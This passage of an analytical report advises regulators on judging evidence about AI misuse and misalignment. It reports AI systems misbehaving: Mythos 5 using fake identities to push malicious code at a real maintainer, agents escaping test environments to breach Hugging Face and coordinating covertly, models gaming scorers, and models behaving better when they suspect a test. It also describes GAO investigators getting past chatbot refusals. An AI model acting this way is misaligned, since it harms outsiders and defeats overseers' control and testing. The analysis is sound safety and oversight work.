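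Other researchers doubted that the models were capable of what Anthropic described. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites researchers who had found that agents could not yet perform multi-step tasks without human help. These researchers also saw little advantage in agents over hacking tools that had existed for decades.

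In 2026, Anthropic's own models broke into real organisations during long tests, without anyone directing each step. A general belief that AI agents cannot do such work is therefore no longer a good reason to doubt that Claude did it for spies in 2025. The test incidents do not prove that it did, because they mostly involved newer models, and the complaint about missing evidence is as strong as before.

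Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. According to heise online, the researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", and the report does present Claude as crucial to defending against the attacks it describes. When Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the news by calling for urgent AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was giving away model weights at the time and stood to lose from rules against doing so. Regulators can't tell from either company's interests what happened on the victims' networks.

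House members asked Dario Amodei to testify about the campaign in December 2025. The following June, a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) about a suspected China-linked group that had used AI agents against Asian technology firms. The agents could map a target and switch between tools based on their own reasoning. These attacks resemble the campaign Anthropic described, which makes it more plausible that such campaigns happen. But they were different attacks, and the testimony did not confirm Anthropic's account of GTG-1002.

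No victim, government or rival company appears to have publicly confirmed the GTG-1002 campaign. China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking, which it would presumably have said whether or not the accusation was true. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the same way of operating had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but this adds little independent evidence because it comes from the same team that reported the campaign.

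A regulator could reasonably accept that somebody used Claude extensively in real intrusions. Anthropic holds the account records, and the story embarrassed the company by showing that its safeguards had failed to stop the attackers from using Claude. The claims that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that the attackers were linked to the Chinese state deserve less confidence until someone outside the company has seen the evidence for them.

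Claude's part in the campaign also needs checking. Anthropic said that users had tricked the model, which would make the whole episode a case of misuse. But the campaign ran over multiple days, and signs that it was not an ordinary security test may have accumulated. Anthropic found in 2026 experiments that its models could explain away such signs when they had a task to finish. To learn whether Claude was simply deceived, an investigator could rerun the transcripts with stronger evidence of a real attack and see whether it stops.

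### Later threat-intelligence reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains much more that outsiders can check. For a network of more than 20 fake dating apps, the company published web domains, a network address and the names of software packages. It counted over 4,700 AI personas that talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. It also gave Apple and Google further details relevant to their app stores.

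In another case, a group Anthropic considers Russian broke into companies that run hotel wifi and used the access to infect guests' devices. Anthropic named the malware, published indicators, and noted that Microsoft had described the same method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. It also said the group was consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian espionage operation. If Microsoft worked from its own data, a regulator has two independent sources for the attacks.

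However, Microsoft's report does not corroborate what Claude contributed. Indicators can show that a server or a piece of malware exists, but only the AI developer's records show which parts the model wrote. A regulator should therefore look for separate evidence that the attack happened and that AI made it worse.

Evidence that AI made the attacks worse is still thin. Anthropic tries to judge uplift in each case, but its case studies cover only attacks that used AI. In one extortion case, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. That is fast, but it may not be faster than the same criminals managed before they had Claude. A comparison with their earlier break-ins might show whether it was.

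Anthropic sometimes stated what it did not know. It said it had limited visibility of a Yemeni group's missile programme. It inferred that one of the group's rocket tests had failed, since the group returned within hours to ask Claude why. It also said it could not verify a Russian drone team's claims of state funding. These statements let a regulator weigh each part of a case separately.

Whether the five biology cases count as misuse depends on the definition. They involve working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons, and who reached Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic states that it is not claiming they intended harm, so none of the five is a confirmed case of misuse under a definition that requires intent. The cases are still worrying, because they are evidence that researchers evaded access controls and that some hid what they were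 working on.

The amount of help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This search is especially valuable because, unlike a collection of striking cases, it gives a total against which to compare the number of concerning efforts.

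Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and the biological agents involved. It had good reason to, since publishing these details could endanger people or help someone make a weapon, but outsiders therefore cannot check its reading of the cases. A regulator with suitable biologists on staff could review the cases in confidence.

The report also covers illicit distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival model's answers without permission. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million such exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. It argued that this is a safety problem because its safeguards do not transfer to the copy. That may be right, but Anthropic is also the injured party accusing a competitor, so a regulator should not add these figures to counts of harm to the public.

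OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 described more familiar crimes, several of which Reuters covered in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026). One group used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, and OpenAI estimated that the scam probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Other accounts impersonated lawyers and US law enforcement to target people who had already lost money to fraud. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement worked on a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

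The dating scam would be one of the easier cases to corroborate, because fraud victims complain to banks and the police. Investigators could check Indonesian complaint records to see whether the figure of hundreds of victims a month is about right. Measuring the model's contribution would be harder, since scammers wrote persuasive advertisements long before ChatGPT. Investigators could compare the scam's revenue before and after the group started using ChatGPT, though other changes in the business might explain a rise.

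### How an uplift study works

An uplift study compares the performance of people who have a model with that of similar people who do not. The researchers choose harmless tasks that need the same skills as the harmful one, then recruit participants who resemble the attackers they are worried about. They assign participants to groups at random, so that neither group is likely to get most of the talented or hard-working people. Both groups get the same time and materials. Ideally, the graders do not know who had the model.

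Regulators need a comparison group to judge how much a chatbot helps. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a difficult task with a chatbot's help. If 28 of 100 others complete it with only a search engine, the chatbot has added little. If only 3 do, it has multiplied their chances by ten. A regulator who was told only about the 30 successes could not tell which was the case.

The result also depends on which tools the comparison group gets. A developer might give that group a rival's model instead of a search engine, arguing that an attacker could use the rival's model anyway. Attackers do switch models. For example, one platform in Anthropic's biology cases sent the questions that Claude would refuse to more permissive models. But if every developer used its rivals as the baseline, each could truthfully report that its own model added almost nothing, even if all the models together had made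 the crime much easier. Regulators should ask developers to compare their models with both no AI and the best alternative model.

Hong and colleagues came closest to this design in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, either with AI models or with the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

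If the two groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. That is too few to show that the models made no difference. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with the models raising the completion rate by about six percentage points, nearly doubling it. A trial of this size would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the AI group's rate had reached roughly 22%. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though chance could explain the difference.

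The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI models of mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists. It is poor evidence about smaller effects, and it did not test trained biologists, who might get more from a model because they know what to ask and can spot its mistakes. Developers had also released more capable models by the time the results came out, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to be public.

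### Expert exercises and the missing argument

Recent system cards rely instead on exercises with experts. Specialists work with the model on a dangerous subject, or examine its plans, and judge how useful it was. They can notice a subtle error that would ruin an experiment, or a suggestion that would save months. A developer can also finish the exercise before a release. But these exercises lack a control group of similar experts working without the model. An expert who reports that the model saved him a week is estimating how long the work would have taken without it, and he may be wrong.

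Developers could improve these exercises without running a full trial. Each expert could do two tasks of similar difficulty, using the model on only one of them, chosen at random. This would compare each expert's work with and without the model, so it would need fewer people than a trial with separate groups. With a dozen experts the result would still be rough, but it would measure uplift rather than give an impression of it.

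Good measurements are not enough if the developer never explains what follows from them. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their models' test results, many of which looked strong, meant that the models were safe. Suppose a model outscores most biologists on a test of laboratory problems, and its developer concludes that the model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. The developer might be right, perhaps because the hard part is physical skill that no written test measures, but it has to make that argument and support it.

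Anthropic's risk reports now set out arguments as well as scores, which is a partial improvement. But in its published reviews of the August 2026 report, METR does not test the argument about biological weapons.

The conclusion developers have to defend has also changed. In its September misuse report, Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It could no longer give that assurance for its current models, so it had released the most capable ones with stronger restrictions. Anthropic's case for safety now depends much less on the limits of its models' abilities and much more on whether its safeguards work.

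### The GAO's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested such safeguards in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. Its report is dated 16 October and became public on 18 November.

The GAO used surveys and web traffic to pick four widely used chatbots: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the GAO randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four refused some requests, but the investigators got past the refusals every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They withheld their prompts and methods, and did not reveal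 which chatbot had produced which plan.

The GAO checked the plans by consulting experts, doing its own research and visiting sites. It judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps and a date when the expected event was not taking place. For safety, the investigators did not try every instruction. They assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded.

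The GAO established what CSET calls plausibility by showing that a determined user could get dangerous help from four products that anyone could buy. The tests were covert, so the companies could not prepare for them. For a regulator, the results are stronger evidence about the safeguards than a developer's own test of the same products would be.

The tests are much weaker evidence about performance. There were too few trials for statistical significance, and the four chatbots can't be ranked because the scenarios differed. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added. The GAO pointed to its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack. Both can be right,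 but only a breakdown of each plan by source would show how much the chatbots mattered.

FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's objection that the GAO had no baseline without AI and so could not measure marginal risk, the danger a chatbot adds to what people can already find. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the investigation. Anthropic is right, but its own threat-intelligence reports also describe uplift without such a baseline, so a regulator should hold them to the same standard as the GAO's findings.

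One company told the GAO that about a third of more than 300 prompts had been refused, a third had received harmless answers, and the rest had been redirected to something safer. Kevin Walsh of the GAO said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", and that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted. A high refusal rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

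All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. The GAO had used the consumer versions available that spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who stressed the age of the ChatGPT version. This is a fair point about today's risk, but it does not excuse the safeguards the public relied on in the spring.

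OpenAI also offered some evidence of improvement. It gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests behind 325 earlier responses, and the new model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI conceded that three of the original responses had fallen short of its policies, and said the new model refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside the company had verified this when the GAO published its report. The replay was also an easier test than the original, because the prompts were fixed, while a real attacker changes his approach after each refusal. A better check would give new investigators another 12 hours with the new model.

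SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, argued that the GAO had used paid US accounts, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones and moderates differently. That policy may make sense for most users, but it would not stop an attacker in the United States who was willing to pay for a subscription.

The companies' detection of the investigators was inconsistent too. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and the auditors could not tell whether these were safety measures or errors. The companies' alerts and account records would help to clarify this, and would show whether any staff had looked at the conversations as they happened.

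Anthropic asked the GAO for enough detail to reproduce the results, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Regulators should agree to such requests under strict confidentiality, because a developer has to find a weakness before it can fix it. But they should hold back some of their methods for the retest, because the developer may block only the prompts it has seen and leave the underlying weakness in place.

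Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, said the report made clear that the threat "is no longer theoretical". The tests support her in showing that the safeguards failed, but they provide no estimate of how many people would attempt such an attack or how many of those would fail without a chatbot. Given what is at stake, a legislator could reasonably require better safeguards on this evidence alone, but should not cite it as a measure of how much more likely attacks have become.

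### Safeguards that were not running

The GAO could test only the products it could buy. It could not have found the eleven-month gap in biological-weapons filters that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report, because that gap affected contractors' conversations.

The gap opened in May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. Readers of the company's announcements would have known about the filters and might have assumed they covered everyone. Testing the filters would not have corrected that impression, because a test measures how many dangerous requests a filter catches when it is switched on. A regulator also needs to know how much of the traffic passes through the filter. For example, a filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests it checks, but checks only 80% of all dangerous requests, stops about 79% of them.

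How serious the gap is depends on who the contractors were and what they asked. They were probably less dangerous than anonymous members of the public, since somebody had hired them and could presumably identify them. But contractors may get access to models or settings that customers do not. A developer that has kept the conversations can run its filters over them and count how many the filters would have blocked. An outside biologist could then read the flagged conversations and a random sample of the others, in case the filters missed something.

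Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing that its filters had not applied to a large group of users, a failure outsiders were unlikely to discover. But the public learned of it only about four months after the gap had closed. During the eleven months it was open, anyone who judged the risk by the quality of the filters was leaving out those users.

Even when filters are switched on, they cover only what their designers intended. In the September biology cases, Anthropic's filters confined one researcher's most dangerous work to weak models but let two toxin projects proceed largely unimpeded. The company says this was by design, because the filters are meant mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and no filter can reliably detect what an expert intends. It therefore wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to vetted users. This may well be the best available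 approach, though it also favours developers of closed models.

The number of accounts a developer bans is weak evidence of how many malicious users it has stopped, because banned users can return. After Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists hidden access to Claude, the operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. How long banned users stay away would be a better measure, although a developer can record only the returns it notices.

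### What to request

The evidence to ask for depends on the claim:

- **A model can do something harmful:** the exact version, the date, the type of account, which safeguards were on, and the number of failed attempts. The developer should also supply enough detail, in confidence, for another tester to repeat the result.
- **A model adds little or a lot to a person's abilities:** results from a comparison group, the tools that group had, and the measure of success that the researchers chose before they began.
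- **Experts found a model safe or dangerous:** every expert's full assessment, including the ones that disagree with the summary, and any work the same experts did without the model.
- **Criminals or spies have used a model:** transcripts, account records, indicators of compromise, and a confidential list of victims who can confirm the attack.
- **AI did a certain share of the work:** what the developer counted, and the records from which someone else could count it again.
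- **A particular state or group was responsible:** the evidence for the link, the developer's confidence in it, and the other suspects it considered.
- **Safeguards prevent the harm:** every route by which anyone can reach the model, including staff and contractors, with the dates on which each safeguard was running.
- **The results show that a model is safe to release:** the argument that connects the two, and the result that would have led the developer to decide otherwise.

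## Checking evidence of misalignment

Investigators who suspect misuse can look for a person, who may have left behind accounts, payments and victims, but a suspected case of misalignment has no human suspect. The claim is about what a model tends to do, so proof that it did something once is only initial evidence. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says that testing whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance is a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do.

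Behaviour also depends heavily on the test. In Anthropic's reruns, for example, a single prohibition stopped Opus 4.7's attacks. A statement such as "this model attacks strangers" therefore means little without details of the task, instructions, tools and number of attempts.

Models may also notice that they are in a test, and this can distort the results in either direction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, distinguish simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, so the test overstates the danger. A model that thinks someone is checking its alignment may behave unusually well, so the test understates the danger.

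Finally, a model's written reasoning may not match what drives its behavior, as Anthropic learned when it withdrew its July explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI concede that they relied heavily on models' reasoning and answers, and that it is unclear how to verify either. They add that they could not have understood their incident without the written reasoning.

### What each method can show

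A transcript shows what a model did, in what order, and what information it had at each step, but not how often it would do the same again or which piece of information led it to act that way. Investigators should ask for the model's original reasoning instead of a summary by another AI model. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes a point in the UK case where Mythos 5's reasoning was so deceptive that the summarising model apparently refused to process it. Investigators with only the summary would have missed one of the most important passages.

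Rerunning a model from a chosen point with some facts changed can show which facts affect its behavior. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. AISI's researchers changed facts in that summary, then either let the model continue or asked it questions. Another AI system simulated the outside world's responses so that nothing reached the internet, though a model that noticed the simulation might behave oddly.

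Repeating a test on other models shows whether the behaviour is specific to one model. In summer 2026, for example, Anthropic ran simulations of misbehaving agents on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. A low rate of misbehaviour can be misleading, because a model may simply lack the skill to behave badly. Models may also differ in how easily they recognise that they are being tested.

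Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe is a simple statistical detector that learns which patterns in those numbers accompany a behavior such as lying. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an experiment in which probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

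Even that accuracy may not be enough when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, such a probe would catch at most 99 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be right. A probe is therefore more useful for choosing which transcripts to read than for proving that a model is deceptive. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outside testers rarely have.

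### AISI's test of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. In 10 of the runs, a model did something unauthorised to real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, which leaves one run for GPT-5.6 Sol.

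A regulator should not treat the 10 runs as 10 independent pieces of evidence, because one agent left login details behind and agents in later runs found and reused them.

In the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then found that a machine in the simulated network kept contacting GitHub, a code-sharing site, and wrongly assumed that a project there was part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team saw unusual data leaving its research systems, and contained it within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

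The transcript can support opposite conclusions about what the model understood. According to Obsolete, Mythos 5 ruled out one method early on because it would cause real harm, then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. It eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine", but still continued. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. AISI's answer was a better first answer than Anthropic's confident one about its own incidents, because it left the question open until someone had run experiments.

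### What each organisation made of the faulty set-up

AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, had not told them to stay off the internet, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the instructions for some challenges also mistakenly put a network off limits even though the intended solution required it. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway in seven of the ten runs where it had these instructions. The mistake made the task impossible to complete honestly, but the model could have reported that it was stuck.

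AISI conceded that its own design choices "enabled the behaviour" to some degree, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests. AISI (2026) argued that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. But it did not treat its set-up as a full explanation of what happened, and it investigated the model's behaviour separately.

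Anthropic's first statement, in August, called for a conversation about how to test capable agents safely and promised an investigation. This emphasis suited the company because it directed attention to the testers. But neither organisation ended up blaming the set-up alone. In October Anthropic still pointed out that AISI had disabled its safeguards, which it said would have flagged the behaviour. It also called the model's use of false identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), had never seen such conduct in its own tests.

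AISI's evidence is useful because AISI has no model to sell. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* notes that critics who accuse the companies of scaremongering would find it harder to accuse a government institute. But AISI also operated the model here, so evidence against the model makes AISI's own mistakes look smaller. And because AISI tests dangerous models, it may gain importance when models prove dangerous. The experiments deserve more weight than either organisation's independence.

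### Two sets of reruns

Anthropic replayed the most serious transcript from a point before the attack. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models in similar conditions. Taken at face value, these results mean that replacing Mythos 5 with any of those three in the same faulty set-up would have prevented at least five in six of the attacks. This is strong evidence that Mythos 5's behaviour was a substantial cause of the attack, unless the other models held back because they recognised that they were being tested.

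Deterring the model before the attack was much easier than stopping it partway through. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's notes before the attack to warn that its actions could hurt real people, the model started the attack in only 13% of replays. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised that only to 5%. Anthropic again attributes this to momentum, and thinks the model came to believe its plan was sound because of its own progress notes.

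AISI's experiment started later, when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. The researchers made up to 16 edits to the model's summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was an uninvolved human or that the internet was real. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. But when they asked it about the attack instead, roughly four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope.

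One warning had a large effect in Anthropic's replays, while 16 edits had none in AISI's, probably because the replays started at different points. Anthropic's warning came before the model had committed to the attack, whereas AISI's edits came when the attack was almost ready. Regulators should therefore ask where in the transcript a replay began, since a developer could get a more reassuring figure by starting early or a more alarming one by starting late.

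AISI also added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the prohibition clearly worked better than the facts had, as in Anthropic's Opus 4.7 reruns. That difference is worrying because nobody can write a prohibition for every stranger a model might encounter. However, AISI put its prohibition in the summary, whereas operators usually put such limits in the instructions, where a model might obey them more reliably.

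Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5 but not Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models, all from Anthropic.

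Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked details of how Anthropic had trained the model. A regulator with the power to demand those details could take the investigation further than AISI did. In the meantime, it should give little weight to a model's statement that it would never do something.

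### Signs of biased reasoning

Both organisations concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards finishing its task. AISI listed 15 kinds of argument it considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human programmer who uses an AI assistant would also have such a file, so the file's likelihood ratio is about 1.

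Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All of its invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the attack to continue.

That one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real and graders who know the right answer may overlook a bad argument for it. The comparison between models is more reliable because AISI applied the same list to all of them.

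Both organisations also think the model was trying to complete its assignment, not pursue aims of its own. AISI considers this likely but difficult to analyse. Anthropic concludes more firmly that the model remained focused on its task throughout.

The agreement between AISI and Anthropic counts for less than two independent findings would, because they worked closely together, analysed the same transcripts and discussed their results before publishing on the same day. But they ran different experiments, and the results could have contradicted each other. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which will be more useful if METR forms its view before discussing the case with either organisation.

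### Better training or better detection of tests

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to newer models' better results, while AISI cannot rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised they were being evaluated. The explanation matters for safety and also commercially, because Anthropic can market a better-aligned model as an improvement.

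AISI's main evidence comes from a larger experiment with 100 simulated hacking challenges and eight models. Each model began with notes on failed attempts at the challenge. The researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to someone who was not part of the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back in other runs | What complicates the result |
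|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | It rarely mentioned an alignment test, but often identified one when asked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | It usually wrote that the responses to its actions were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | It often ran out of room for text before finishing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | It wrote in 24% of runs that the responses were fabricated |
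| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | It was much more aware of alignment tests than Mythos 5 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | As for Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | As for Opus 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | It might attack if the obstacles were easier to overcome |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or outside its task, but it may have been trying to pass a test. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be impractical, so a more capable model with the same attitude might carry one out. A regulator who saw only the scores would miss both problems.

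Mythos 5's result is the hardest to dismiss as an effect of testing. Its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs, and it described the online services it reached as real more often than as simulated. But when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of answers. The question itself may have prompted those answers. Even so, a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

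GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, which they were. Although its attacks went beyond its instructions, it may have made them because it believed it was in a simulation. AISI left Astra out of its reruns of the July incident for this reason. The three OpenAI models in the experiment were more likely to recognise the simulation with each generation.

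This affects how regulators should interpret the fall in misaligned outcomes that OpenAI reported when it launched Astra. They should ask how often each model's output mentioned that it might be in a test, and what the rates of misaligned outcomes were in the runs without such a mention.

Suppose a new model suspects an alignment test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in 5% of the others. Its published score would be 1%. If it suspects nothing in ordinary use and behaves as it did in those other runs, it will attack in 5% of comparable situations. That is far below Mythos 5's 60%, but five times the published score.

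The two explanations are hard to separate because runs in which a model suspects a test may also differ in other ways. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, as AISI is trying to do, and see whether good behaviour declines as suspicion falls. A developer with access to a model's activations could try to find the signal that accompanies suspicion, weaken it, and rerun the test. It could also look for the same behaviour in records of the model's ordinary work. If a newer model still behaves well under all these conditions, better training becomes the more likely explanation.

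AISI used Opus 5 to run the simulated scenarios and was also testing Opus 5, among other models. A model might recognise its own style in the responses it receives. Repeating the experiment with another developer's model running the scenarios would show whether this changed the results.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that its surroundings are simulated. The July incident is a good reason to follow that advice, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking a real person.

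### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face reported that an autonomous agent had reached limited internal datasets and some service credentials. According to The Indian Express's summary, OpenAI said that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and retrieved the answers to a benchmark, a standard test of ability. OpenAI also stressed that it had given the models broader capabilities than usual to measure their hacking skills.

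Later investigations by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, described a much larger incident in reports published on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents were involved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

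METR also disagreed with OpenAI's early account of the motive. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The two motives call for different fixes. Hiding the answers would remove the reason for stealing them, but agents interested in the scorer might still attack whatever system does the marking. If an explanation of motive rests mainly on what the agents wrote, it has the same weakness as Anthropic's July explanation, and reruns would be better evidence.

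Sceptics have offered more ordinary explanations for the summer's incidents. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the companies' disclosures were a stunt to promote their products. The Decoder emphasised the test conditions, in which developers had tuned models to score well on hacking benchmarks, removed their safety measures and let them reach the internet. Obsolete took the danger more seriously but also attributed the deception in the UK case to the models trying to finish their tasks. It complained that OpenAI's first report seemed intended as much to promote the models' hacking abilities as to inform the public.

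The attack on Hugging Face may have required both poor security and a badly behaved model, so evidence of one does not rule out the other. It is harder to settle whether the agents were overdoing what their training had rewarded or had goals of their own. Either would be misalignment, because OpenAI did not intend its models to attack another company, but the remedies differ. If training rewarded the behaviour, OpenAI can change the training and check whether the behaviour declines, whereas agents with goals of their own might hide them during that check.

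Several observations could help to separate these readings:

| What to examine | If the agents were pursuing a score or a finished task | If they had goals beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns in which agents learn that they already have full marks | They mostly stop | They continue |
| Reruns with an honest way to give up | Many take it | Few take it, or they use it only when it helps another aim |
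| What agents did with their access after getting what the task required | Little or nothing | They kept it, extended it or used it for something unrelated |
| What they concealed, and from whom | Things that could lower the score | Things with no bearing on the score |
| The same model trained without flawed tasks | The behaviour declines in varied and realistic tests | The behaviour persists, or declines only in obvious tests |

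No single row is decisive. An agent might keep its access in case a later task needs it, and a flawed training task could teach a general habit that outlasts the task. A regulator could be more confident if several rows pointed the same way. For Anthropic's incidents and the UK test, the available evidence mostly suggests that the models were pursuing a task. For example, one of Anthropic's models gave up in every rerun that let it do so without penalty.

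The roughly 500 agents that did not join the attack on Hugging Face are also valuable evidence. If most of them never saw the messages, the unauthorised board was probably a major cause, and closing it would have limited the damage. If many read the messages and declined, investigators can compare their instructions and reasoning with those of the 700 agents that took part. Investigators should not treat those 700 as having made separate decisions, because the agents were influencing one another.

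### Can tests of behaviour verify safety?

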